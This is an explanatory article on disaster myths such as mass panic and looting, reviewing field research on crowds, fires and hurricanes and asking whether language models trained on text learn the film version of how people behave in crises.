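# Disaster myths in text and language models' beliefs about how people behave in crises

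## What is a disaster myth, and how can a language model have beliefs about people?

A disaster myth is a widely held belief about human behavior in disasters that research contradicts, such as the belief that crowds usually panic. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) cites the films *Independence Day*, *Armageddon* and *Earthquake in New York*, in which people climb over friends, family and strangers to save themselves. Researchers who studied the 1953 tornado in Flint and Beecher, Michigan, found that survivors and people from the edge of the damaged area rescued between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 927 casualties and took them to hospitals within three to four hours. They had almost no help from official bodies, according to *Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971). Fewer than one in five people in the stricken area had any contact with a disaster agency in those early hours.

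Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text that include both versions of events. A model that has learned the film version could give bad advice to someone in an emergency or to an official planning for one.

The official definition of "disaster" is broader than the one used in early research. *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the glossary of the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR), defines a disaster as a serious disruption of a community or society, at any scale, that occurs when a hazardous event interacts with local conditions of exposure and vulnerability and causes losses. Charles Fritz, a founder of disaster research, meant an event "concentrated in time and space" that puts a society in severe danger and disrupts its structure. *Disasters without Borders* notes that this wording confined early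 work to sudden events in a limited area. According to the encyclopedia entry *Disaster Research*, most researchers also exclude riots, wars and terrorist attacks because someone intends the harm. The findings therefore come mainly from tornadoes, floods, hurricanes, earthquakes, fires and explosions, and are less certain to apply to riots or slow famines.

### The main myths

Quarantelli and Dynes set out six popular images of disaster behavior in 1971, and Quarantelli returned to the subject in *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008). The two lists overlap heavily. Between them they contain these beliefs:

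- Panic: people in danger lose their heads and save themselves at the expense of others.
- Helplessness: survivors are too dazed to act, and wait for outsiders to rescue, feed and house them.
- Looting and crime: thieves and profiteers take over once the police are busy elsewhere.
- Social breakdown: morale and order collapse, and only firm leadership from outside can restore them.
- Abandoned posts: police officers, nurses and other responders desert their work to look after their families.
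- Mass flight: a warning sends whole towns onto the roads.

Two of these terms need definitions because people use them loosely. Mass panic means that many people at once flee or otherwise protect themselves in ways that ignore social ties and make the danger worse. Fear and prompt escape do not count as panic, and some researchers would drop the word altogether. Looting means stealing from homes or businesses when a disaster makes it possible, and does not include taking food, water or medicine to survive.

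The belief that responders desert their posts has perhaps the most direct evidence against it. Quarantelli and Dynes drew on interviews with more than 3,000 members of organizations in nearly 100 disasters and never found a person who had abandoned an important emergency duty because of anxiety. Their explanation was that hospitals, police forces and fire departments run around the clock, so they have two to three times the staff they need at any one moment, and people tend to stay on after a shift or report in when off duty. A police captain who is worried about his home can also send a patrol car past it. Interviews could miss some desertions, since few people volunteer that they left a post, but the two sociologists also collected reports on the conduct of thousands of other workers.

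The myth of helplessness has some basis, since some survivors of sudden, violent disasters do fall into a state of apathy that researchers call the disaster syndrome. It passes within hours, sometimes minutes, and in a sample survey after one very large tornado, at most 14 percent of victims had shown even its early signs. Officials usually have more trouble getting people to leave than preventing mass flight. When Hurricane Carla struck in 1961, more than half a million people left the coast of Texas and Louisiana, by far the largest evacuation in recent American history at the time. But even though more than half the population had over four days' warning, about 35 percent of residents stayed in their own homes, and another 22 percent stayed elsewhere in their own community, mostly with friends and relatives.

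The evidence against some disaster myths is stronger than the evidence against others. In *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, Quarantelli judged that after fifty years of further research there were still solid data that people do not panic, do not abandon important roles, are not passive, and do rise to the demands of a disaster. He called looting very rare in typical disasters in Western-type societies but thought it unclear how common it is elsewhere, and he accepted that mass looting can occur in catastrophes when other social conditions favor it. The pioneers of disaster research also counted severe mental health consequences among the myths, but researchers now sharply dispute whether that belief is a myth, so it does not belong on a list of settled errors.

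A disaster myth is a false belief about how people usually behave in disasters, so an occasional stampede or looter does not make it true. Clarke acknowledges that soccer crowds occasionally stampede and that uncontrolled flight does happen. Usual behavior may also vary from place to place. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* warns that most field studies took place in the United States, and that social, cultural, economic and political differences make it risky to apply their findings to other countries. *Disaster Research* reports that helping outweighs antisocial behavior everywhere researchers have looked, but that they have done the least research in developing countries, where most disasters happen.

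### Where the research came from

A few scholars wrote about disasters before the Second World War, starting with Samuel Prince, whose 1920 dissertation dealt with the explosion of a munitions ship in the harbor of Halifax, Canada. Nobody built on that work for three decades. Continuous research began in the early 1950s, when the US military wanted to know how American civilians would react to a nuclear or biological attack. Since nobody could observe such an attack, the military paid university teams to study peacetime disasters. According to *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster* (Van Brown and Vollman, 2026), military officials already assumed that people would panic, turn aggressive or freeze with fear.

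Some evidence already contradicted this. During the war the American government had set up the Strategic Bombing Survey to measure the effects of air attack on a country. The historian Ghamari-Tabrizi quotes its summary report on Europe, which credited civilians with "surprising resistance to the terror and hardships of repeated air attack". Their morale fell, but they kept working efficiently as long as they had the physical means. According to Clarke, the survey's researchers found little chaos in the bombed cities of Germany and Japan, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

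The main project of the 1950s ran from 1950 to 1954 at the National Opinion Research Center, a survey institute at the University of Chicago. Fritz directed its field teams, and E. L. Quarantelli trained under him as a graduate student. The project made fieldwork at the scene the standard way to gather evidence about disasters. A parallel group at the University of Maryland had a more specific task, which the chapter *Historical Context* quotes as "developing methods for the prevention of panic". The field studies found so little of the expected behavior that the researchers began to speak of "disaster myths". Fritz went further in *Disasters and Mental Health*, an essay he wrote in 1961 that was not published until 1996. He asked why large disasters "produce such mentally healthy conditions", a question he knew many readers would find incredible.

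Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and J. Eugene Haas founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963. The center, which moved to the University of Delaware in 1985, describes itself as the first in the world devoted to the social science of disasters. According to *The Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware* (2019), its purpose was to help American decision makers understand how citizens would respond in a crisis, and its staff had gone on some 700 quick-response deployments by 2019. The Office of Civil Defense and the Air Force funded its first projects (Buchanan 2018, *A Half-Century of Service and Scholarship*).

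The sponsors expected panic and paid in part for ways to prevent it, so a wish to please them cannot explain the researchers' findings, which went against that expectation. The findings are weaker as evidence about nuclear attack, because a tornado leaves most of a region's hospitals, roads and food stocks intact, and a nuclear attack might not. The researchers could only infer an answer to the sponsors' original question from smaller events.

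### How a language model learns from text

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Developers build one in two stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of web pages, books, news and other writing. Given the words "When the alarm sounded, the crowd began to", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including "run", "scream", "file" and tens of thousands of others. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word in the original document more probable. Over trillions of pieces of text, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and a great deal of information about what people tend to do next.

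No step in pretraining checks the text against the world. The model learns to predict thrillers, news bulletins and field studies alike, and it would predict thrillers less well if it expected orderly exits in them. Pretraining teaches it how writers continue a sentence about an alarm. That can differ from how crowds respond to one, and an important reason is reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. The model may also learn that the continuation depends on the kind of document, so it can describe a stampede in one setting and a calm evacuation in another.

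Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model example answers to imitate, train it toward the answers that human raters prefer, and reward it for doing tasks well. This changes which of the many possible continuations a user sees. If raters prefer accurate answers, a model may learn to answer a question about panic with a summary of the research. But its expectations about how people behave may not change in tasks where nobody mentions panic.

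### What it means for a model to believe something

A model believes a claim, in a sense that researchers can test, if it affirms the claim consistently across differently worded questions and relies on it in related tasks. This definition concerns behavior and implies nothing about consciousness. A chatbot has no belief about whether crowds panic if its answer changes to match whatever the question hints at. A chatbot that always says crowds rarely panic, but plans for a stampede, doesn't meet the definition either, because it doesn't rely on its answer in a related task.

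A language model's beliefs about people in disasters can show in its answers to questions, its predictions, its portrayals of people in stories or simulations, and its actions. An example from Quarantelli and Dynes can illustrate all four. They imagined a disaster that destroys the homes of 10,000 people in a community of 100,000, and asked how many would need public shelter. Real events suggest that most would not. After a Massachusetts tornado left about 10,000 people homeless, the authorities housed fewer than 5 percent of them. In a California flood, 9,260 of more than 50,000 evacuees registered at Red Cross shelters. The share during Hurricane Carla was 23 percent, which Quarantelli and Dynes considered extraordinarily high for an American disaster. Most people went to relatives, friends and neighbors.

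Suppose an emergency manager brings this case to a model. If the manager asks whether disaster survivors depend on the authorities for shelter, the model may correctly answer that most of them make their own arrangements. If the manager then asks for a number, the model may still predict that 6,000 people will turn up at the shelters that night, even though its first answer implies a much lower figure. The manager might also ask for a short story about the evening to use in a staff exercise, or set up a simulation in which the model plays a hundred residents one at a time. A model told to act as a particular person is called a simulated agent, and all hundred agents might wander the streets waiting for a bus. Finally, the manager might let the model act by ordering cots, drafting the public announcement, and dividing the available staff between shelters and search parties.

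A mismatch between these does not always reveal a mistaken belief. If a user asks for a disaster-film script, a model that includes a stampede has interpreted the request correctly. The same stampede would be an error in a simulation meant to forecast an evacuation. Actions are even harder to interpret, because they depend on the consequences of being wrong as well as on expectations. A planner who expects 500 people may sensibly order 2,000 cots, since spare cots are cheap and a shortage would leave people sleeping on the floor. To test whether an overly large order comes from a belief that survivors are helpless, a researcher would have to vary the information the model has about survivors, keep the consequences of ordering too many or too few cots the same, and see whether the order changes.

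Do language models expect people in disasters to behave worse than field research shows they do, and if so, in which of these four ways? Where they do, how much harm could their advice, forecasts and actions cause, and how could developers find and correct the mistake?

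## Do people panic in disasters, or help each other?

On May 28, 1977, a fire killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a large nightclub in Southgate, Kentucky. It is one of the hardest tests of the claim that crowds rarely panic. According to Clarke, about 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room, which had three exits. *Dinner Disaster* (2021), an account in the National Fire Protection Association's magazine, NFPA Journal, reports that they were the last people in the building to hear about the fire and that smoke and flames soon cut off two of the exits.

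A grand jury blamed the victims' "panic" for the deaths in the 1977 Beverly Hills Supper Club fire. But the jury noted that people in the Cabaret Room "failed to react and remained seated" after hearing that they should leave, according to a newspaper chronology in US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky*. People who stay seated during a fire are not panicking, and some of these people got up too late to escape.

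The sociologist Norris Johnson studied this fire and a crush at a concert by the Who in Cincinnati two years later. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, called Johnson's findings unambiguous: people felt strong emotions, but most of them cooperated, and the social order did not break down. Everyday roles and manners persisted too. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on survivors, reports that people in the fire gave more help to the elderly and infirm than to the able-bodied, and that men in the crush tried to help women more often than the reverse. According to a 1981 report from NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, the eleven people who died at the concert were trying to get into the arena, so the crowd was not fleeing from anything.

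Young (2024), in *Where the Smoke Was Coming From*, used police statements and evacuation maps from the Beverly Hills Supper Club fire to build a dataset covering 1,448 of the 2,400 or more people in the building. Employees did much to direct the evacuation, and those who dealt with customers felt responsible for "their" patrons. In the Cabaret Room's orchestra, the string players left immediately, while the brass players were slower to respond and died. Young could not establish why, partly because the brass players could not be interviewed. The string players may have left sooner because heat damages a violin more easily than a trumpet, but they were also all women, and the brass players were all men.

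### Delay is more common than flight

Slow reactions also appear in studies of other buildings. *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster* (Mawson, 2005) describes a study of people who escaped the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Researchers collected 480 first-person accounts and were able to analyze 324. Although 83 percent of the survivors judged the situation to be very serious within the first few minutes, only 55 percent left immediately. Another 20 percent secured files and searched their floors before leaving, 13 percent stopped to fetch belongings, and 8 percent decided to stay and then changed their minds. The remaining 4 percent escaped after collapsing ceilings and walls had trapped them. Many said the people around them were calm and helpful. People who waited too long to escape could not give accounts, so the true share who delayed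 may be higher.

Disbelief explains part of the delay. In an apartment building fire in Winnipeg, Canada, 44 percent of the occupants assumed the alarm was false. More than half took their time leaving, and one in six of those who got out went back inside even though they could see smoke and flames. The first signs of danger are often ambiguous. At first, people in the main bar at Beverly Hills could not tell the fire's smoke from the cigarette smoke they expected to see.

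People who are unsure whether they are in danger look for more information. They ask others what is going on, watch whether anyone else is leaving, or look for the source of a strange smell. Researchers call this milling. *Survivors' Solidarity and Attachment in the Immediate Aftermath of the Typhoon Haiyan*, a study of a storm in the Philippines, describes survivors milling for an extended period before deciding what to do. Milling can delay escape, and a few minutes can determine who gets out of a burning building. But it is close to the opposite of panic, because people are waiting for a good reason to move.

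Milling may also explain an older finding that seems to support the myth of helplessness. According to Mawson, a 1951 study of community disasters found that only 12 to 25 percent of adults fled on learning that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was imminent. At least three-quarters moved about in ways the study described as aimless and irrelevant. But someone walking down a corridor to ask a neighbor about the alarm may look aimless to an observer. Some people do freeze. Drury, Carter and colleagues put the share at 15 percent, close to the 14 percent of tornado victims who showed early signs of the disaster syndrome. That is enough people to matter in an evacuation, but freezing is not the usual response.

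A false alarm in Sweden let researchers survey a whole population without deaths distorting the sample. A radio station broadcast a fictitious news program about an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. A survey of 1,089 people found that fewer than 10 percent had believed the story at all and about 1 percent had done anything in response. Most of those had contacted relatives or neighbors, and none had fled. Since so few people believed the broadcast, the survey is better evidence that people doubt alarming news than that they stay calm once they accept it. Reactions to the 1938 American radio play *The War of the Worlds* are more useful for judging how people act when they believe such news. Mawson, drawing on research from the time, reports that most listeners who believed in the Martian invasion and were frightened by it contacted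 relatives and friends instead of running away.

### Why groups stay together

Mawson thinks that people usually respond to danger by seeking out familiar people and places, and that flight is part of this response. People who run from a fire are also running toward something, such as the entrance they came in by, their home or their children. On this account, separation from loved ones is more stressful than physical danger. During the bombing of London in the Second World War, children showed no particular distress even at very violent scenes if a parent was with them. The children who became seriously disturbed were those separated from their parents.

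How people react should then depend on who is with them as well as on how much danger they see. Mawson combines the two into four typical outcomes:

| Perceived danger | Familiar people are present | Familiar people are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | People stay put and draw closer together | People leave in an orderly way, usually for home |
| Severe | People usually stay together and sometimes leave as a group | People flee intensely toward familiar people and places elsewhere, which observers often call mass panic |

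The best evidence for this account comes from a fire at Summerland, a holiday complex on the Isle of Man, which killed 50 of about 3,000 people. The psychologist Jonathan Sime analyzed statements the police took from 500 survivors. About half of those who were apart from their companions when the fire began still left with the rest of their group, and 73 percent left with at least one member of it. If people under threat thought only of themselves, we would expect families to have broken up in the rush for the exits. Most people headed for the familiar main entrance.

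These attachments also led to deaths. All 13 people who died in one of Summerland's bars had been with their group when they learned of the fire, and their groups had been slow to leave. People who were alone in that bar left sooner, and none of them was seriously injured. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, researchers interviewed 350 people and found that groups with close ties were the slowest to start leaving. Studies that rely on survivors may miss the worst behavior, because its victims are dead. The Summerland researchers also had some information about the dead, which suggested that they died because they stayed with their groups and left late.

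Young used a computer simulation to test whether ties of this kind are enough to explain who escapes. In her model, PrioritEvac, simulated people react to fire and smoke, look for companions and sometimes turn back for them, but there is no rule for panic. She first applied it to the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people. The model produced an average of 111 deaths, while a simpler model in which everyone went to the closest exit produced 50. Among about twenty models Young compared, hers came closest overall to the actual deaths and use of exits. But she had designed it with that fire in mind, and the comparison does not show how well a model with both social ties and panic would have done. Her results show that a model without panic can reproduce a deadly evacuation, but they do not show that no one panicked.

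Mawson also discusses the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the case that most interested the military sponsors of early disaster research. He argues that survivors were terrified but left calmly, in groups, and tried to get home, and that the confusion, hysteria and mass flight described in some reports were not typical. He relies mostly on survivors' recollections, some recorded decades later, so this evidence is weaker than the statements from Summerland.

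### Why strangers help

Attachment to family and friends cannot explain why people in emergencies risk their lives for strangers. The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher proposed that danger itself can turn strangers into a group. *Are we in this together?*, a 2023 study of drones for emergency work, sets out the process, which has roughly four steps:

1. People happen to be in the same place for their own reasons, like commuters in a train carriage.
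2. Something threatens all of them, and they see that the others face the same threat.
3. This sense of common fate changes how they think of themselves. Each of them starts to think in terms of "us".
4. People care about members of their own group even when they do not know or like them, so they help, take turns and expect help in return.

The idea comes from self-categorization theory, which says that people can define themselves as individuals or as members of a group, depending on the situation. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for themselves?*, tested the idea in interviews with 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including sinking ships, fires, a bombing and the crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in England. They classed the 12 survivors who clearly described a sense of unity with strangers as identifying strongly with the crowd. The other nine felt little unity or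 were ambiguous about it.

Ninety-two percent of the strong identifiers described a shared sense of danger, compared with 67 percent of the others. Two-thirds of the strong identifiers said they had helped someone, compared with one-third of the others. One Hillsborough survivor recalled that people "stopped being supporters of a football team and were just people". By contrast, a woman who saw no danger at an overcrowded beach party in Brighton felt that everyone outside her circle of friends was an enemy, and complained of people barging past her. Altogether, the interviewees reported seeing 48 survivors help others and 9 behave selfishly. Most of the help did not involve friends or relatives.

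This last result fits poorly with Mawson's account, which predicts that people who are alone among strangers in severe danger will flee intensely, sometimes competing with one another. Many of these interviewees were among strangers, and they reported far more help than competition. The two accounts could still both be right, with attachment explaining where people go and why families are slow to leave, and shared identity explaining why someone stops to lift a stranger off the ground.

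However, the samples are small, and a gap between 8 of 12 people and 3 of 9 could easily arise by chance. The researchers recruited most of their interviewees through newspaper advertisements, so people with shameful stories may have stayed away. Some of the events had happened many years earlier, including a hotel fire in 1971. People also like to remember themselves as helpful. Drury, Cocking and Reicher replied that their interviewees described help from others even more often than their own, and that strong identifiers also reported more courtesy and self-control, which people have less reason to lie about. They accepted that interviews are better evidence of what survivors felt and wanted to say than of what happened.

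Such a study has no accounts from people who died, which could bias it in either direction. It misses people whom the crowd pushed aside and crushed, as well as people who died going back for a stranger.

Two later sources add some evidence beyond the 21 interviews. In *20 years since the London bombings*, Drury (2025) recalls that after bombs exploded on three London underground trains and a bus in July 2005, the same team gathered dozens of accounts of what people on the trains had seen and done. A rush-hour train is a good place to test the theory because most passengers are strangers with no common purpose. *Are we in this together?* lists terrorist attacks among the emergencies in which researchers have found a shared group membership in survivors.

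The other source is a survey, described by Drury, Carter and colleagues, of a representative sample of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile. People with more exposure to the disaster had a stronger sense of common fate, and those with a stronger sense of common fate identified more with other survivors. People who identified more with other survivors gave more emotional support. They also expected to receive more support, which in turn predicted giving practical help. Common fate had no direct link to helping, which fits the theory that it leads people to help by making them identify with each other. But the survey questioned people only once, so it can't rule out that helping neighbors made people identify with them.

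*Social movements and collective behavior*, a 2023 review, reports that not every disaster has an altruistic stage, and that when one occurs, it usually ends after a few weeks and does not remove existing social differences and conflicts.

### When people do run or compete

Quarantelli began to set out the conditions for panic in 1954. In the theory that grew out of this and related work, people flee as a crowd when they believe they are in serious danger and their escape routes are limited or closing. They must also have some hope of getting out. Quarantelli pointed out in a later article that people trapped in a sunken submarine or a collapsed mine do not panic, because they see no way to escape. Panic should therefore be most likely in a situation like a theater fire, where people can see an exit that might soon be blocked.

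Mawson accepts that the theory fits theater fires but argues that its two conditions are not sufficient, since people often stay put when both seem to be present. They may not be necessary either. The American military historian S. L. A. Marshall described seven incidents in the Second World War in which troops suddenly ran to the rear. Each began when one or more men ran for a legitimate or reasonable purpose that others nearby did not understand. The sociologist Neil Smelser thought the others took the running as a sign that they were in danger and their escape routes were closing. Mawson suggests that the soldiers, who depended on one another, thought they were being abandoned and ran to keep up with their comrades. Marshall's observations fit either explanation.

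People can compete for a way out without being irrational. Johnson (1987), in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, proposed the term "unregulated competition" for cases in which behavior becomes aggressive and selfish. He attributed it to how people come to define their situation. If everyone else seems to be pushing for a narrow door, someone who waits politely may never reach it. Each person then has a reason to push, and the pushing blocks the door for everyone. Drury, Carter and colleagues, whose 2019 review defends the view that panic is rare, acknowledge that people in some evacuations acted individually and coordinated poorly for this kind of reason.

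Many deaths that news reports attribute to stampedes are caused by compression in dense crowds. When a crowd is dense enough, people cannot choose where to move. Pressure passes from body to body, and those at the back cannot see that those at the front have nowhere to go. Victims often suffocate standing up because they cannot expand their chests. Cocking discusses one crush that the media widely reported as a stampede, although an investigation later found that most victims had died of compression. At Hillsborough in 1989, police opened the gates and directed fans into pens that were already overcrowded. Barr and colleagues (2023), who studied a crush that killed 173 people at a London underground station during the Second World War, note that psychologists and disaster researchers have discredited the notions of "panic" and "stampede".

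The number of deaths in a crush is therefore a poor measure of how people behaved. The hardest cases combine flight and density. At a football stadium in Accra, Ghana, in 2001, fans threw missiles at one another and the police fired tear gas. The crowd tried to get away, but most of the exits were locked, and 126 people died. Their flight contributed to the crush, but they were fleeing a real danger toward exits that should have been open. Cocking's research on riots suggests that people can flee like this without being ruthless. He found that crowds scattering from police charges ran only briefly and that people tried to pick up those who had fallen.

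### Is panic rare only by definition?

If panic means irrational flight, running from a burning building can never be panic, because it is rational. Researchers who use that definition will conclude that panic is rare however people behave. Mawson makes the related point that observers usually decide afterward that a crowd panicked, especially if many people died, and that behavior they consider excessive may have seemed reasonable to someone inside who could not see the exits. Judgments made in hindsight are therefore a poor measure of whether people acted irrationally.

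Critics can also object to how Drury, Cocking and Reicher interpreted their interviews. About half of the survivors said there had been "mass panic", but the researchers concluded there had not, while accepting what the same people said about helping. They seem to have believed witnesses only when the testimony suited their theory.

The researchers defend their interpretation by pointing out that they asked survivors what they meant. Survivors who spoke of mass panic also described help and, in most cases, orderly behavior. When questioned further, some who identified strongly with the crowd denied that the crowd as a whole had panicked. Others said that only one or two people had panicked, or used the word to mean fear and screaming. The researchers suggest that "mass panic" is a ready-made phrase from news and films that people use when they talk about emergencies. This is a reasonable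 reading of the interviews, and the counts of specific acts are better evidence for it than any general label could be.

Focusing on those acts also avoids the problem with the definition. The claim that people ignore social ties can be tested, because a witness can see whether a father leaves his children behind or a guest climbs over someone on the floor. Studies of the fires at Summerland and Beverly Hills found that families and groups of friends left together, often too slowly. So there is good evidence that antisocial flight is uncommon, but whether irrational flight is uncommon depends heavily on who judges what is rational.

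*Myths About Disasters* (Williams, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) describes panic as short-lived and occurring only in specific circumstances. This is more accurate than saying that people never panic.

Researchers still disagree over whether to keep "panic" as a scientific term. In 1980, NIST published the papers from a panel on the question chaired by Quarantelli, including Mawson's "Is the Concept of Panic Useful for Scientific Purposes?" By 2001, Quarantelli thought sociologists who study collective behavior might stop using "panic" as a technical term. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, prefers to keep the concept and compare its forms. He distinguishes five uses: panic attacks in individuals, outbreaks of unexplained symptoms in groups, flight from danger, moral panics about supposedly dangerous people, and widespread anxiety in whole societies.

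Aguirre also offers a new general definition, under which people panic when they feel short of time and respond to a threat together and spontaneously, by following new norms or forming new relationships. They don't have to act selfishly, so strangers who form a line to pass children out of a smoky theater could be panicking. Aguirre still agrees that panic flight is rare in disasters. How often people panic therefore depends on which definition a researcher picks, and a survey that only asks whether people "panic" in disasters will count respondents who mean fear together with those who mean trampling.

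### Panic buying

Shoppers who empty the shelves before a storm are not fleeing, so "panic buying" does not meet the definition of mass panic. Scientific American cites the phrase as an example of how television newscasters perpetuate the stereotype of hysterical crowds. But some academic definitions of panic include economic behavior. Smelser defined panic as "collective flight based on a hysterical belief" and applied the term to investors who rush to sell.

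Store shelves can empty even when nobody panics. Suppose a store stocks 100 packs of toilet paper for 100 households that normally buy one pack a week. If a storm warning leads each household to buy two, the store sells out after 50 customers, although no household has taken more than one extra week's supply. Anyone who expects a shortage has a good reason to shop early and buy extra, so the expectation can cause a shortage or make it worse.

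Bank runs work similarly. A depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first, and a sound bank can fail if enough depositors think this way. Johnson's 1987 article included a 1985 bank run alongside the fire and the concert crush, and his idea of unregulated competition fits it well. People do compete in such cases, and some may be frightened or greedy, but empty shelves are not evidence of either. In the store example, a limit of one pack per customer would end the shortage without changing anyone's state of mind.

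## How common are looting and violence after disasters?

Far more people hear about looting after a disaster than lose anything to it. *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters* (Milsten, Kang and Nemeth, 2024) describes a National Opinion Research Center survey that asked residents about theft after tornadoes struck Arkansas in 1952. In the damaged areas, 58 percent of people had heard stories of looting, as had 52 percent in areas the tornadoes missed. Only 9 percent had lost property they thought looters might have taken. In White County, researchers found just two thefts for gain, of a cash register and a grand piano, although many sightseers had taken small items as souvenirs.

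The 9 percent is probably too high, because a tornado scatters belongings for miles and owners often can't tell whether the wind or a thief took them. *Consumption insurance vs. criminal know how* (Sepúlveda and Ormeño, 2011) cites a similar figure, 8 percent, from a survey after the 1972 floods in Pennsylvania. These numbers are small compared with the rumors but not trivial. *The lasting effects of natural disasters on property crime* (García Hombrados, 2019) reports that burglars broke into roughly 5 to 7 percent of homes in Chilean cities in an ordinary year.

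### Looting in riots and in disasters

People who expect looting after a hurricane may be thinking of riots. *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1994) argues that looting after disasters is fundamentally different from looting in riots. In the American riots of the late 1960s, local residents looted together and in public, chose their targets, and had their community's support. After a typical disaster, the few people who loot usually act alone and in secret, take things of little value, and come from outside the community, which strongly condemns them. Some have belonged to security forces sent to keep order.

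His explanation, developed with Dynes, was that a riot grows out of a conflict within a community, while a disaster strikes from outside and gives everyone the same urgent problems. People then agree on what matters most, and differences in status temporarily become less important. Van Brown (2026), in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, objects that this assumes too much agreement. Hurricane Katrina did not affect everyone in New Orleans alike, because many of the poorest residents had no cars and could not leave before the storm.

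Quarantelli also reported that ordinary crime usually falls during a disaster, whether measured by reports to the police or by arrests. Part of the drop could be due to police no longer writing parking tickets, but that would not explain a fall in most kinds of crime. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan fit his account. Crime in the affected areas fell by 18.2 percent from the previous year, compared with 6.6 percent nationally, although thieves took cash from some homes and stores.

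He allowed for a second exception besides mass looting under unusual social conditions. Where theft is already common and few people disapprove of it, a lot of theft could occur after a disaster even if the disaster caused none of it. Researchers therefore have to know how much theft there was before a disaster to tell whether the disaster increased it.

### St. Croix after Hurricane Hugo

Mass looting did occur on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. The storm affected an area from the Caribbean to North Carolina, but only St. Croix had significant looting. Field teams from the Disaster Research Center surveyed every business in the major shopping centers and concluded that the looting was massive.

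Researchers have blamed several conditions. The hurricane destroyed more than 90 percent of the island's homes and infrastructure, local officials were ineffective, and victims lost hope of getting help. Crime and class inequality were already high, and Quarantelli added that the police were corrupt. These conditions all occurred together on one island, so no one can say how much each contributed.

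Two Category 5 hurricanes, Irma and Maria, struck the same territory within two weeks in 2017. Federal aid was slow again, and crews took two to three months to restore electricity. News reports described "looters armed with machetes". Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse interviewed 68 people two months after Maria, including members of 30 households, 20 business owners and 15 police officers. A third of the households believed that looting had taken place, because it had after Hugo and after another hurricane in 1995. None of them had suffered a burglary or knew a neighbor who had, and the police officers knew of no looted homes or businesses.

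Police statistics, however, show a 4 percent rise in reported burglaries compared with the year before the hurricanes, with a spike in the first four months and then a sharp decline. Louis-Charles and colleagues think people were taking what they needed until aid arrived. That is plausible, but burglary totals don't show what people took. Thirty households are also too few to rule out a small rise. If burglars had struck 3 percent of homes, a random sample of 30 would still contain no victims about 40 percent of the time.

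Still, nothing on the scale of the 1989 looting happened in 2017, so severe damage and slow aid were evidently not enough to cause mass looting. A strict curfew and the early arrival of the National Guard may have helped prevent it, as several business owners believed, and so may neighbors helping one another, as many residents described.

### New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina

The evidence from New Orleans is harder to reconcile with the claim that crime falls. In *School Kids and Oil Rigs*, Frailing and Harper (2010) used burglary as a substitute for looting because police departments record burglaries in a fairly standard way. They compared burglary rates in the months before and after Katrina in 2005 with those before and after the city's 1947 and 1965 hurricanes. The rates were significantly higher around Katrina, both before and after the storm. According to the security company Pinkerton,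 Frailing and Harper found that burglary rose by almost 200 percent from the month before Katrina to the month after.

New Orleans's high burglary rate before the storm partly supports Quarantelli's second exception. But burglary tripled after the storm, which the existing problem alone would not explain. The storm or the response to it must have made burglary easier, more attractive or more likely to be recorded.

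In *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Barsky, Trainor and Torres (2006) suggested instead that theft and burglary had declined in New Orleans. They drew on 64 interviews that a Disaster Research Center team conducted in Louisiana in September 2005. A temporary jail for looters at the city's train station had recorded 237 arrests by September 28, while the city had averaged 48.7 thefts and burglaries a day in 2004. This comparison is weak because it compares arrests with crimes, and many thefts never lead to an arrest. Most residents had also left the city. Frailing and Harper at least compared burglaries with burglaries, so they provide better evidence on whether theft increased.

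The interviews are more useful for describing where the looting took place. Officials reported more of it downtown than outside the city, and one said looters had mainly targeted businesses. In nearby Slidell, police had arrested only five or six people for breaking into stores and taking luxury goods. Many interviewees thought that existing criminals had taken advantage of the lack of law enforcement, and a Slidell sergeant recognized some looters as people with arrest records. Others pointed to inequality. In 1999, 27.9 percent of New Orleans residents lived below the poverty line, compared with 12.4 percent of Americans.

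Van Brown also cites New Orleans's history of violence and police misconduct. The city had 59 murders per 100,000 people in 2004, compared with seven in New York, and the New Orleans police had disbanded their vice squad in 1993 after allegations of theft. Despite this history, many stories of violence after Katrina turned out to be rumors. Milsten and colleagues cite an analysis of FBI figures in which the murder rate dropped immediately after the storm, rose for six months, and returned to its earlier level after July 2006. Burglary and murder therefore moved in opposite directions at first, which is a reason not to treat "crime after disasters" as a single thing.

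### Haiti and Chile in 2010

No one seems to have counted looting after the earthquake in Haiti in early 2010. The accounts that Milsten and colleagues reviewed came mostly from journalists and a report to the US Congress. They describe food trucks with armed escorts, attacks on aid deliveries, and at least one lynching of an accused looter while police stood by. But journalists at the general hospital in Port-au-Prince saw no violence there, and two reporters who described pockets of anarchy wrote that cooperation prevailed nearly everywhere else.

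Before the earthquake, more than half of Haitians lived on less than a dollar a day, and 81 percent of the population did not get the minimum daily food ration. Severe need and weak law enforcement are plausible causes of the looting that occurred. The reports show that looting happened in some places, but they don't show how common it was.

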